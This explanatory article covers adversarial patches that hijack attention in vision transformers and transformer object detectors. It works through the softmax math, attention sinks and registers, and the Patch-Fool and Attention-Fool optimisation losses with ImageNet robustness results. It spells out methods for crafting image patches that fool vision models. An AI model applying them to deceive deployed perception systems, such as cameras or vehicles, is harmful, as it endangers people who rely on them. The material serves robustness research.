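# Adversarial patches that hijack attention in vision transformers and object detectors

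## What are adversarial patches, attention and object detection?

An adversarial patch is a small, visible region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a computer vision model fail. The attacker can paste it into a digital image or print it and place it in front of a camera. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced the technique in *Adversarial Patch*. In their best-known demonstration, the image classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a tabletop with a banana and a notebook as "banana" with 97% confidence. After they placed the patch on the table as a printed sticker and photographed the scene again, VGG16 labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence.

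Most earlier attacks changed every pixel by an amount too small to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) turned a classifier's answer from "panda" to "gibbon" with changes the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. They explained that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, and an attacker moves each input by ε in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by εmn. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, so moving each one by 1/255 of the brightness range raises the output by about 590m.

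A patch concentrates the change in fewer inputs. A 16×16 square holds only 768 of them, about 0.5% of the image, but each can move to black or full brightness. If the square starts out mid-grey, the same linear model's output shifts by up to 384m, which is the same order of magnitude. Deep networks are not linear, so this estimate is only a rough guide, but it suggests why a defence against faint changes may do nothing against a patch, a concern that Brown and colleagues raised. Noise over the whole image is also hard to apply to a web camera or a car, where the attacker does not control every pixel, according to *DPatch* (2018), an early attack on object detectors.

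### The attacker's problem

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, write the task as an optimisation problem, here with slightly changed symbols:

p* = arg max over p of loss( f( paste(x, p, L) ), y )

Here x is the image, y its correct label and f the model. The function "paste" overwrites the pixels of x at location L with the patch p. The attacker looks for the patch's pixel values, each between 0 and 1, that make the model's loss as large as possible. The loss the attacker ultimately cares about is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but it is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient doesn't show how to change a pixel. Attackers therefore usually maximise the cross-entropy instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class.

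The standard search method is projected gradient descent. The attacker fills the patch with random pixels, runs the model, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each patch pixel, which shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attacker then changes every pixel by one small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value (the "projection"), and runs the model again. Lovisotto and colleagues ran 250 such steps on their image classifiers, starting with a step size of 8/255 and shrinking it over time.

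Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested the search in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by restarting it from 100,000 random points for each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. But their experiments covered faint changes to small images, and the conjecture concerns one fixed loss. Lovisotto and colleagues obtained stronger patches against transformers by adding a loss term that targets attention.

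### Threat models

A threat model states what the attacker knows and may do. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, and can either optimise the patch on other models and hope that it transfers, or query the target model and learn from its outputs. Brown and colleagues used the first approach, optimising a patch on four classifiers and testing it on a fifth. *PatchCleanser* (2021) describes a later method, PatchAttack, which searches for a patch by reinforcement learning.

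The attacker may also want a patch for a single image or a universal patch that works on many. To make a universal patch, Brown and colleagues maximised the average log-probability of their chosen class over random images, locations, rotations and sizes. This attack is targeted because the attacker picks the wrong answer, whereas an untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer. More demanding attacks tend to need larger patches. Brown and colleagues contrast their patches with an untargeted white-box attack that fooled a classifier on most images by changing one pixel in each 32×32 image, 0.1% of its area. As a control, they also tried an ordinary picture of a toaster, which worked far less well than an optimised patch of the same size.

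The patch's location also matters. Some attackers fix it in advance, while others search for the most damaging spot, as Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did for transformers in *Patch-Fool*. A digital attack edits the image file, while a physical attack must still work after the patch is printed and photographed from different angles and in different light. When Brown and colleagues tried their printed patch on a third-party phone app, it sometimes worked, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

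| | Brown and colleagues | Fu and colleagues | Lovisotto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | white-box and black-box | white-box | white-box |
| Images per patch | many | one | one |
| Aim | targeted | untargeted | mainly untargeted on classifiers; targeted at "background" on detectors |
| Location | random | the spot with the highest attention score | fixed, near the top-left corner |
| Setting | digital and printed | digital | digital |

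### Vision transformers

Until about 2020, nearly all strong image models were convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, so each output depends only on a small neighbourhood, and distant regions influence each other only after many layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with almost no changes to the design.

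The original vision transformer first cuts the image into square tiles. These are called "patches" in the original paper, but this section uses "tiles" to avoid confusion with adversarial patches. Cutting an H×W-pixel image into P×P-pixel tiles gives N = HW/P² tiles, so a 224×224 image with 16×16 tiles yields 196. Each 16×16 tile is a list of 768 numbers, one per pixel for each of three colours. A learned linear map turns the list into a vector, the tile's token, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the tile's position. It then puts one extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

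The 197 tokens pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the base model. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the classifier predicts the class from the class token alone. The class token starts out identical for every image, so all its information about a particular image, including any patch in it, comes through attention.

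### How attention works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define the operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V stack these vectors for all tokens, and d is the dimension of each query and key. For each token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with every key and divides by √d to get the attention logits. The softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive attention weights that sum to 1. The token's output is the weighted average of the values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likens this to a memory searched by content, with keys as the addresses and values as the stored contents.

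A small case shows the arithmetic. Let d = 4 and take the query (2, 2, 0, 0) with three keys:

- (1, 1, 0, 0), with dot product 4 and logit 4/√4 = 2
- (1, 0, 0, 0), with dot product 2 and logit 1
- (0, 0, 1, 1), with dot product 0 and logit 0

The exponentials of 2, 1 and 0 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing by the sum gives attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output is about 14.2, close to the first value. Changing only the third key, to (5, 0, 1, 1), raises its dot product with the query to 10 and its logit to 5. The weights become 0.05, 0.02 and 0.94, and the output rises to 28.9, although the values are unchanged.

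Dividing by √d keeps the logits from growing too large. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products make the softmax's gradients almost vanish. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The base vision transformer has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it computes 144 tables of attention weights for each image.

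In self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the same set of tokens. Cross-attention, which matters for the detectors below, takes queries from one set and keys and values from another.

### Attention weights and saliency maps

Writers on patches often use "attention" to mean a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each region of the image affects the output. One common way to make a saliency map is to compute the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. A transformer computes attention weights and uses them to produce its output. An analyst computes a saliency map afterwards, and can do so for any network with gradients, including a convolutional network that has no attention weights. Fu and colleagues therefore used attention scores to choose where to attack transformers, and a saliency map to choose where to attack convolutional networks.

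The two measures can disagree, since a token may receive a large attention weight and still pass on a value that barely changes the final answer. A third, looser usage goes back to Brown and colleagues, who suggested that a classifier has to find the most "salient" item in a picture because each training image has one label, and that their patch is more salient than any real object. They said they believed this was why the attack works, but they did not measure saliency.

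### Object detectors

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while an object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A patch can disrupt a detector's output well beyond the spot it covers. Lovisotto and colleagues made one detector miss most objects in the scene with a patch near the corner. Brown and colleagues had earlier expected a toaster patch to make a detector report a toaster at that spot without affecting the rest of the image.

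Convolutional detectors start with guesses about where objects are. In *Faster R-CNN* (2015), a widely used design, a convolutional network turns the image into a grid of features called the feature map. A second network, the region proposal network, places candidate boxes of preset shapes, called anchors, over this grid. For each anchor, it predicts an objectness score, which is how likely the box is to contain any object, and a correction to the box's position and size. Many candidates land on the same object. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), non-maximum suppression removes the overlapping ones before a final stage classifies and refines the remaining boxes.

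Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any others whose overlap with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. Overlap means intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes on the same dog score 0.9 and 0.8 and have an overlap of 0.7, then with a threshold of 0.5 the algorithm deletes the 0.8 box.

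One-stage detectors such as YOLO skip the proposal stage and predict classes and boxes directly. Gu and Jafarnejadsani (2025) point out in *Segment and Recover* that in both designs a patch can disrupt the detection of objects some distance away, because each unit deep in the network draws on a large area of the image. An attacker can also target the scores directly, lowering objectness to hide an object or raising it to create a false one.

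*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that works without anchors or non-maximum suppression. A convolutional network first shrinks the image by a factor of 32 in each direction. Each cell of the resulting feature map becomes a token, so an 800×800 image gives 25×25 = 625 tokens. A transformer encoder then applies self-attention, which lets every token use information from every other token.

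The decoder has a fixed set of learned vectors called object queries, 100 in the published model. *MDETR* (2021), a later system built on DETR, describes them as slots that the model fills with objects. Self-attention lets the queries exchange information, and cross-attention lets each one gather information from the encoder's tokens. Each query then outputs either a class and a box or "no object". During training, a matching procedure pairs each real object with exactly one query and penalises duplicates, so the trained detector needs no separate step to remove them. Carion and colleagues tested this by adding such a step, non-maximum suppression, and at the last decoder layers it slightly lowered the score by removing correct boxes.

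Removing DETR's encoder layers, which share information across the whole image, lowered average precision by 3.9 points overall and by 6.0 points on large objects. This sharing therefore helps DETR find objects, but it also lets a patch in one corner directly influence tokens everywhere else.

### Measuring the damage

The two common measures for classifiers are robust accuracy and fooling rate. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly under attack. The fooling rate is the share of originally correct classifications that the attack turns into errors. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack. If the attack leaves 200 of those 800 correct and corrects none of the model's original errors, robust accuracy is 20% and the fooling rate is 75%. A weaker model that starts with 600 correct and also keeps 200 has the same robust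 accuracy but a fooling rate of 67%. For targeted attacks, researchers often report how often the model outputs the attacker's chosen class, which is a stricter measure than either.

A measure of detector accuracy has to account for both missed objects and false detections. A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and its overlap with a real object exceeds a threshold. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Adding boxes in order from the most to the least confident traces a curve of precision against recall, and average precision summarises that curve for one class. Mean average precision, or mAP, averages over classes and, on the standard COCO dataset of everyday scenes, over several overlap thresholds. The threshold makes a large difference. The basic DETR model scores 62.4 out of 100 at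 a threshold of 0.5, 44.2 at 0.75, and 42.0 when averaged over all the COCO thresholds.

A low mAP under attack does not show which kind of error caused it. Missed objects always reduce recall, but false boxes lower mAP only if they rank above correct ones, so a patch that fills an image with low-confidence false boxes may hardly change the score.

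## Why can a few pixels capture most of a transformer's attention?

In the base vision transformer, a patch the size of one tile supplies only one of 197 tokens, but that token can receive nearly all of a query's attention. This is because the softmax exponentiates the logits, so a key whose logit is moderately higher than the rest can get most of the weight. If the model averaged its 196 image tiles instead, the patch would make up about 0.5% of the result, regardless of its pixels.

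### How large a lead the key needs

Suppose that 196 of the 197 keys have the same logit for some query, and that the patch's key has a logit higher by g. The common part cancels, and the attention weight of the patch's key is

α = e^g / (e^g + 196)

The weight reaches one half when e^g = 196, a lead of about 5.3. It reaches 99% when e^g is 99 times 196, a lead of about 9.9. Detectors have more tokens, at least 2,500 in the higher-resolution DETR models that Lovisotto and colleagues attacked. With 2,500 tokens, the required leads are about 7.8 and 12.4. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of keys, so nearly thirteen times as many keys raise it by only about 2.5.

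| Lead in logit | Weight among 197 keys | Weight among 2,500 keys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 22% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 67% | 14% |
| 8 | 94% | 54% |
| 10 | 99.1% | 90% |

Real logits are not equal. The patch's key receives half the attention when the exponential of its logit equals the sum of the exponentials of all the others, so one other key with a high logit can matter more than a hundred with low ones. If the query already gives another key a logit 8 above the rest, the patch's key needs a logit about 8.1 above the rest to receive half the attention.

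A small change to the key can produce a lead of this size. Each head of the base model uses 64-dimensional queries and keys, so √d is 8. If every entry of the query is 1 or −1, shifting each entry of the key by 0.66, with the same sign as the corresponding query entry, adds 42 to the dot product and 5.3 to the logit. The many small shifts add up, as the pixel changes did in Goodfellow and colleagues' work.

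### Why one key can match nearly all queries

If the attacker moves a key by a vector Δ, its logit for a query q changes by q·Δ/√d. Averaged over all queries, the change is q̄·Δ/√d, where q̄ is the mean query. If the queries point in all directions, q̄ is close to zero, so moving the key raises its logit for some queries and lowers it for others. If the queries share a direction, moving the key in that direction raises its logit for nearly all of them.

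Lovisotto and colleagues observed such an arrangement in trained models. In their plots of DETR, the queries formed one cluster and the keys another, and the patch moved its key out of the key cluster towards the queries. Their plots of a vision transformer look similar, but for each layer they chose the head whose attention changed most, so the plots don't show how common the pattern is. In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) plotted queries and keys from two language models and from vision transformers, and described the two groups as only "sometimes well separated".

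Yeh and colleagues also used a property of the softmax that complicates the cluster explanation. Adding the same vector to every key changes all of a query's logits by the same amount, which leaves its attention weights unchanged. The whole key cluster could therefore be moved on top of the query cluster without changing any weight, so the gap itself cannot be the weakness. The attacker benefits when the mean query is long compared with the spread of the queries around it, and shifting the keys doesn't affect either quantity.

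Such a mean can come from the tokens, if they share a component, or from a constant that many models add when they compute queries. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested the first possibility by adding the same vector to every input of an untrained transformer block. Attention grew more concentrated as the vector grew longer. They then followed a BERT language model through its training. The mean query and mean key drifted along a shared axis, in similar directions in the early layers and opposite directions in the last layers, while attention became more concentrated.

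Godey and colleagues could not repeat this for vision models because they found no released checkpoints from the middle of training. The original vision transformer was also one of their exceptions, because its tokens pointed in rather different directions in every layer. Its queries may still share a direction, since the query matrix can amplify a small common component and the constant added to each query doesn't depend on the tokens. The evidence for a shared query direction in vision models is mostly the plots by Lovisotto and colleagues.

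### A controlled experiment

Lovisotto and colleagues used random tokens instead of images to study when one token can capture the attention. They drew each token entry from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The query matrix multiplied each token by −w and the key matrix multiplied it by w, so the queries clustered around −wμ and the keys around wμ. The attacker could edit only one token, changing each entry by at most ε, and succeeded if at least 95% of the queries gave that token's key an attention weight of 0.99 or more.

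They measured the smallest ε that achieved this and found that it fell as the projection weights w grew, as the dimension d grew, and as the inputs' centre μ moved away from zero.

A short calculation explains all three effects. The attack lowers every entry of the token by ε and therefore every entry of its key by wε. For a given query, this raises the logit by

w²ε(μ√d + z)

where z varies from query to query with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With w = 1, μ = 1, d = 64 and ε = 1, the logit rises by 8 on average, and by at least 6.3 for about 95% of the queries. Raising d to 256 doubles the average rise to 16, and doubling w instead quadruples it to 32. With μ = 0 the average rise is zero, and the edit lowers the logit for about half the queries. (Larger weights also spread out the competing logits, so the formula gives the gain but not the exact ε needed.)

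Trained models plausibly meet these conditions. Their dimensions are large by design, and the normalisation step before each attention layer usually includes a learned offset, which can move the inputs off-centre. To compare the size of the weights, Lovisotto and colleagues computed the largest singular value of the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix. This value is the most that the product can stretch a vector, and it caps the dot product between one token's query and another's key when both tokens have length 1. DeiT-B, in the table below, has the same architecture as the base vision transformer, ViT-B, but a different training recipe.

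| Layer | ViT-B and DeiT-B, random weights | ViT-B, trained | DeiT-B, trained | DETR encoder, random weights | DETR encoder, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 60.96 | 175.28 | 1.27 | 7.93 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 22.67 | 65.86 | 1.29 | 10.61 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 11.76 | 54.19 | 1.25 | 15.35 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 5.88 | 44.95 | 1.27 | 45.26 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 4.91 | 29.36 | 1.28 | 49.82 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 4.83 | 28.72 | 1.26 | 29.30 |

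Training raised the singular value 76-fold in the first layer of ViT-B, but only fourfold in the sixth. However, a larger singular value does not reliably mean that a model is more vulnerable to patches. DeiT-B has the larger value in all six layers, yet it kept more of its accuracy than ViT-B when Lovisotto and colleagues attacked both with patches. The singular value measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction, and a patch may not be able to move its token in that direction.

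The toy setting leaves out much of what a real attacker faces. Its attacker edits the token directly, whereas a patch has to act through pixels, the tile embedding and, beyond the first layer, every earlier layer. The normalisation step also limits how long a token can become. The toy setting has one head, and the best direction for the attack is known in advance. The base vision transformer has 144 heads, and a change that improves the key's match in one may worsen it in another. Gradients through the softmax are often weak, which makes a good patch harder to find. The experiment also stops at the attention weights and has no classifier, so it cannot show that captured attention produces a wrong answer.

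### What the Lipschitz result adds

Papers on attention attacks sometimes cite *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) as background. It proves that standard dot-product self-attention is not Lipschitz when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. This means there is no constant K such that changing the input by any distance changes the output by at most K times that distance.

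The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. A token equal to 0 has logits that are all 0, so it attends equally to every token, and its output is their average. If the token moves slightly away from 0, it attends more to tokens on one side. Its output then changes at a rate that includes the variance of all the tokens, which has no upper limit.

For example, suppose one token is at 0, half of the many other tokens are at 10 and half are at −10, and each logit is the product of two tokens. The output for the token at 0 is 0. Moving that token to 0.01 changes its output to about 1, a hundred times the size of the move. If the other tokens are at 100 and −100, a move of 0.0001 also changes the output to about 1.

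We can infer little about any particular image from this theorem. Kim and colleagues point out that dot-product attention is Lipschitz when its inputs are bounded, as pixel values are. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, likewise describes attention as locally Lipschitz, with bounds that grow with the size of the inputs and the number of tokens. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem to motivate an attack on detectors, but notes that the theorem concerns a worst-case rate, not any specific change to an image. The proof also relies on a steep change in output when the attending token itself changes, whereas a patch has to affect other tokens through its key and value.

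A finite Lipschitz constant would not guarantee safety from patches either. Convolutional networks built from standard layers are Lipschitz, and the toaster sticker fooled one. Repainting a mid-grey 16×16 square in black and full brightness changes the image by about 13.9 in Euclidean distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Even with K = 1, a network's output could therefore change by up to 13.9, which may be more than enough to change the predicted class.

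### When a high attention weight does harm

Suppose the patch raises its attention weight from α₀ to α without changing its value v, and let u be the weighted average of all the other values. The other keys keep their proportions to one another, so the output changes by exactly

(α − α₀)(v − u)

If the patch's value equals the weighted average of the other values, the output doesn't change, however much attention the patch receives. In the earlier three-key example, the output rose because the third value was 30 and the weighted average of the other two was 12.7. If the third value had also been 12.7, the output would have stayed at 12.7.

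The patch can do damage by passing on a misleading value, or by passing on almost nothing and so depriving the query of information from the other tokens. In self-attention, a token's key and value both depend on the same pixels, so an attacker can try to control both. The model has some protection because each layer adds the attention output to the existing token instead of replacing it, and because other heads may still read the rest of the image. Testing whether captured attention causes a particular error therefore requires experiments that change the attention weights or values directly.

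Concentrated attention may make a model easier to disturb. *PatchGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, found that a transformer lost less accuracy under attack on brain scans where its attention was more widely spread. This is a correlation, and the attacks were not adversarial patches. Forcing attention to spread can also do harm. Jayasundara and colleagues made faint changes to the whole image that pushed the attention of tokens on detected objects towards a uniform distribution, and the mAP of a DETR model fell from 42.1 to below 3. Each of those tokens then received nearly the same average of the whole scene instead of the context it needed.

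### Tokens that draw attention without an attack

Some tokens receive a great deal of attention in ordinary images, and the models still classify those images well. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced bright spots in attention maps to about 2% of the tokens, whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as those of the other tokens. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, these unusual tokens appeared only in the three largest models and only after about a third of training. They tended to be on plain background tiles that closely resembled their neighbours.

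To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens. The linear model recovered a tile's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from a long one. Long tokens were much better for recognising what the whole image showed, with 85.2% accuracy on a dataset of car models, against 10.8% for ordinary tokens. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the transformer reuses uninformative tiles to store information about the whole image. They then trained transformers with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The long image tokens disappeared, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

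Researchers call a token that draws attention in this way an attention sink. According to the 2026 survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, registers move the sink from the background tiles to the extra tokens rather than removing it.

Studies of language models suggest that sinks form through much the same geometry as the patch attack. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the key of the first token, a common sink, is unusually short but lies at a small angle to the queries. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) likewise attributes sinks to alignment between queries and the sink's keys, which produces large logit gaps across many inputs. A key can thus match most queries through its direction alone.

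An experiment on vision models shows more clearly that a tile can draw attention without doing harm. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that in one model, fewer than ten neurons in a feed-forward layer seemed to drive the formation of the long tokens. They could move the long tokens to any tile by editing the activity of such neurons, and the class token's attention moved there too. They tried this against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object. On about 1,000 such images, the word fooled the image and text model CLIP 50.5% of the time. After they moved the long tokens onto the tiles with the word, it fooled CLIP only 7.5% of the time, about the same as when they painted over the word.

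The edit turned the misleading tiles into the kind of token that attracts the most attention, yet it weakened the attack. This is probably because such tokens lose their local content, so information about the word no longer reached the output. The attack used a written word rather than an optimised patch, and Jiang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the edit. But the result fits the formula above, in which a high attention weight affects the output only through the value it multiplies.

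Some work connects sinks to deliberate attacks, though not to patches. *Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) describes an attack that deliberately creates a sink in a multimodal language model, so that the text the model generates next is less related to the image. In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) attacked vision transformers with faint changes to the whole image and examined "massive activations", a few extremely large entries inside the tokens. The attack made the largest entries much smaller in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, and somewhat larger in a third model. They compared these entries on only one image per model, which is weak evidence for their conclusion that attacks exploit massive activations.

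Registers move the natural sinks off the image, but this gave the models almost no protection against the faint attacks in those tests. DINOv2's classification accuracy fell from between 80% and 86% to at most 0.3% without registers and at most 0.9% with them. There seems to be no published experiment that tests adversarial patches on the same model with and without registers, so it remains unclear whether natural sinks make patch attacks easier.

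## How is a patch optimised to draw attention in an image classifier?

To make a patch draw attention, an attacker optimises its pixels to raise both the classifier's loss and the attention that other tokens give to the patch. Patch-Fool (Fu and colleagues, 2022) and Attention-Fool (Lovisotto and colleagues, 2022) both do this. Lovisotto and colleagues argue that an attack on the classification loss alone often fails to find patches that capture attention, even when capturing it would cause errors, because the gradient that guides the search contains little information about the attention weights.

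### Why an ordinary attack tends to miss the attention weights

Take one head in one layer. Let X be the matrix of incoming tokens, A the table of attention weights that the head computes from X, and W the matrix that turns tokens into values. The head's output is AXW. When the attacker changes the patch's pixels, both X and A change, and the product rule splits the effect on the output into two terms:

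change in output = (change in A) X W + A (change in X) W

The term with the change in A covers tokens that now attend to different parts of the image. The term with the change in X covers tokens that attend to the same parts with the same weights as before but receive different content from them.

Lovisotto and colleagues divided the size of the weight term by the size of the value term for each entry, then took the median over tokens and heads. Averaged over 100 ImageNet images, ViT-B's median was between 0.03 and 0.08 in each of the first eight layers, so the effect through the weights was typically 12 to 30 times smaller than the effect through the values. They reported a gap of about 20 times for the ViT and DeiT classifiers. The gap was narrower near the output, where the ratio reached 0.25 in ViT-B's last layer and 0.44 in the last layer of the much smaller ViT-T. But the gradient has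 to pass back through all the earlier layers to reach the pixels, so an attack that follows it works almost as if the attention weights were fixed, and mainly changes what the patch's token passes on.

Much of the difficulty in optimising a patch to capture attention comes from the softmax. If a key has attention weight α, a small increase in its logit raises the weight at a rate of α(1 − α). With 197 equally weighted keys, α is about 0.005, and so is the rate. The rate is about fifty times higher, at 0.25, when α is one half, and falls back to 0.01 when α is 0.99. The first optimisation steps therefore barely increase the patch's attention weight, and the gradient at that stage doesn't reflect the much larger increases possible later.

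Projected gradient descent uses only the gradient's sign and moves each pixel by a fixed step, so a small gradient moves the patch as far as a large one. But when the gradient is the sum of a large term and a small one, the large term usually determines the sign, and the small term then has no effect on the step.

The measurement is limited because a median can hide a few heads in which the weight term is large, and because Lovisotto and colleagues took it on natural images, not during an attack. They also noticed that the ViT models had larger ratios than the DeiT models and were generally easier to fool. This is what we would expect from their argument, but they compared only two model families.

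### Patch-Fool

Patch-Fool replaces one whole tile, or up to four, and puts no limit on how far the pixels inside a tile may change. It starts by choosing the tile. For each tile j, Fu and colleagues run the unmodified image through the model and add up the attention that the tile receives in one layer:

s_j = Σ_h Σ_i a_ij

Here a_ij is the attention weight from query i to key j in head h, and the sums run over all heads and queries in that layer. The attack selects the tile with the highest total in layer 5. Fu and colleagues chose an early layer because tokens in later layers mix information from many tiles, so a high total there no longer identifies one place in the image. Selecting the tile this way made a modest difference. When they optimised the patch with cross-entropy alone, DeiT-B's robust accuracy was 22.12% with the highest-scoring tile and 24.76% with a random one.

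The attack then optimises the pixels of the chosen tile p to maximise

J = J_CE + λ Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i a_ip

J_CE is the cross-entropy, l runs over the layers, and λ, which Fu and colleagues fixed at 0.002, balances the two terms. The triple sum is the total attention the patch receives across the whole model.

The two parts can pull a pixel in opposite directions, so Fu and colleagues added a rule from multi-task learning called PCGrad. For each layer, it compares the gradient of the attention loss, g_l, with the gradient of the cross-entropy, g. If their dot product is negative, they conflict, and the rule replaces g_l with

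g_l − (g·g_l / |g|²) g

which removes the part of g_l that points against g. Suppose that a patch had only two pixels, with g = (2, 0) and g_l = (−3, 4) after weighting. The plain sum is (−1, 4), and a small step in that direction would lower the cross-entropy. The rule turns g_l into (0, 4), so the sum becomes (2, 4), and a small step raises both the cross-entropy and the attention.

This rule decides whether the attention loss helps at all. Fu and colleagues ran 250 steps on each of 2,500 ImageNet images and measured DeiT-B's robust accuracy:

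| Loss for DeiT-B | One tile | Two tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 22.12% | 1.32% |
| Cross-entropy plus attention loss, simply added | 63.46% | 16.11% |
| Cross-entropy plus attention loss, with conflict handling | 18.95% | 1.00% |

The attention loss lowered robust accuracy by about three points with conflict handling, but nearly tripled it without. Fu and colleagues attribute the increase to poor convergence.

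The difference in scale between the two parts may explain why. DeiT-B has 12 layers, 12 heads and 197 queries, so the triple sum can reach 28,368, or about 57 after multiplying by λ. The cross-entropy is only 6.9 when the model gives the correct class a probability of one in a thousand. A search that simply adds the two could therefore increase the total far more by collecting attention than by causing an error.

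The published comparison with and without the attention loss covers only DeiT-B. For the smaller DeiT-S, Fu and colleagues measured robust accuracy under different limits on how much each pixel could change. It was 66.83% with a limit of 8/255, 14.50% with 128/255 and 6.25% with no limit. The last figure is identical to the one they report for cross-entropy alone, so these runs may not have used the attention loss. Much of Patch-Fool's strength seems to come from replacing a whole tile without restriction.

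### Attention-Fool

Patch-Fool measures attention after the softmax, so its attention loss has the same weak gradient when the patch's weight is close to 0 or 1. Lovisotto and colleagues measure the logits instead. For head h in layer l, their loss is

L_hl = (1/n) Σ_j (q_j · k_p) / √d

where n is the number of tokens, q_j is the query of token j, k_p is the key of the patch's token, and d is the dimension of queries and keys. This is the average logit of the patch's key over all queries. Apart from a small contribution from the patch's own query, its gradient with respect to k_p is q̄/√d, where q̄ is the mean query. The gradient is just as strong when the patch receives 0.5% of the attention as when it receives 50%, and it pushes the key in whatever direction the queries share.

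The patch captures attention only if the logits of the other keys stay lower than its own, but the loss doesn't include those logits. In the first layer, the patch's pixels can't change the other keys because the other tokens don't yet depend on the patch, but in later layers the pixels can change those keys and raise their logits.

The attacker doesn't know in advance which of the 144 attention heads in a base model are easiest to direct to the patch, so Attention-Fool targets all of them. The heads must first be put on a common scale, because a head with long queries and keys produces large logits regardless of the patch. Lovisotto and colleagues divide every query in a head by the average length of that head's queries, and every key by the average length of its keys. They do this only when computing the loss, so the model runs as usual.

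They then combine the heads with a smooth maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. They apply it first to the heads of each layer and then to the layers, which is the same as a single sum over all heads:

L = log Σ_l Σ_h exp(L_hl)

A head's share of the gradient is exp(L_hl) divided by the sum of exp(L_hl) over all heads. If three heads have losses of 0, 0 and 3, the third receives 91% of the gradient. The search can therefore concentrate on the heads that the patch is already capturing instead of making a little progress in all of them.

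After normalisation, however, the losses can hardly differ this much. With d = 64, a key of average length has an average logit between about −0.125 and 0.125, so the best head's share of the gradient is at most 1.3 times the worst head's. Unless the patch's key grows much longer than the others, the smooth maximum behaves almost like an ordinary average.

A second version of the loss targets only the class token, because the classifier reads its answer there. It replaces the average over all queries with the logit of one query, the class token's:

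L*_hl = (q_class · k_p) / √d

At each step of the search, the attacker records the queries and keys of every head, computes L or L*, adds it to the cross-entropy and uses the gradient of the sum to update the patch.

Lovisotto and colleagues also ran every attack with and without momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running average of the gradients so far, to smooth out steps that would otherwise cancel each other. At each step, the running average m becomes βm + (1 − β)g/|g|, where g is the new gradient, |g| is its length, and β is a constant between 0 and 1.

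### Results on ImageNet

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images, each with its own 16×16 patch in the top-left corner, covering exactly one tile. The attack was untargeted. Models with "384" in their names take 384×384 images, which they cut into 576 tiles. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Loss | ViT-T | ViT-B | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-T | DeiT-B | DeiT-B-384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
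| No attack | 73.5 | 85.0 | 86.4 | 69.4 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 13.5 | 31.2 | 19.8 | 36.0 | 58.8 |
| + all queries | 0.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 13.1 | 35.5 | 55.1 |
| + class token | 0.3 | 2.6 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 33.7 | 57.2 |
| Cross-entropy, with momentum | 0.0 | 3.1 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 16.8 | 41.7 |
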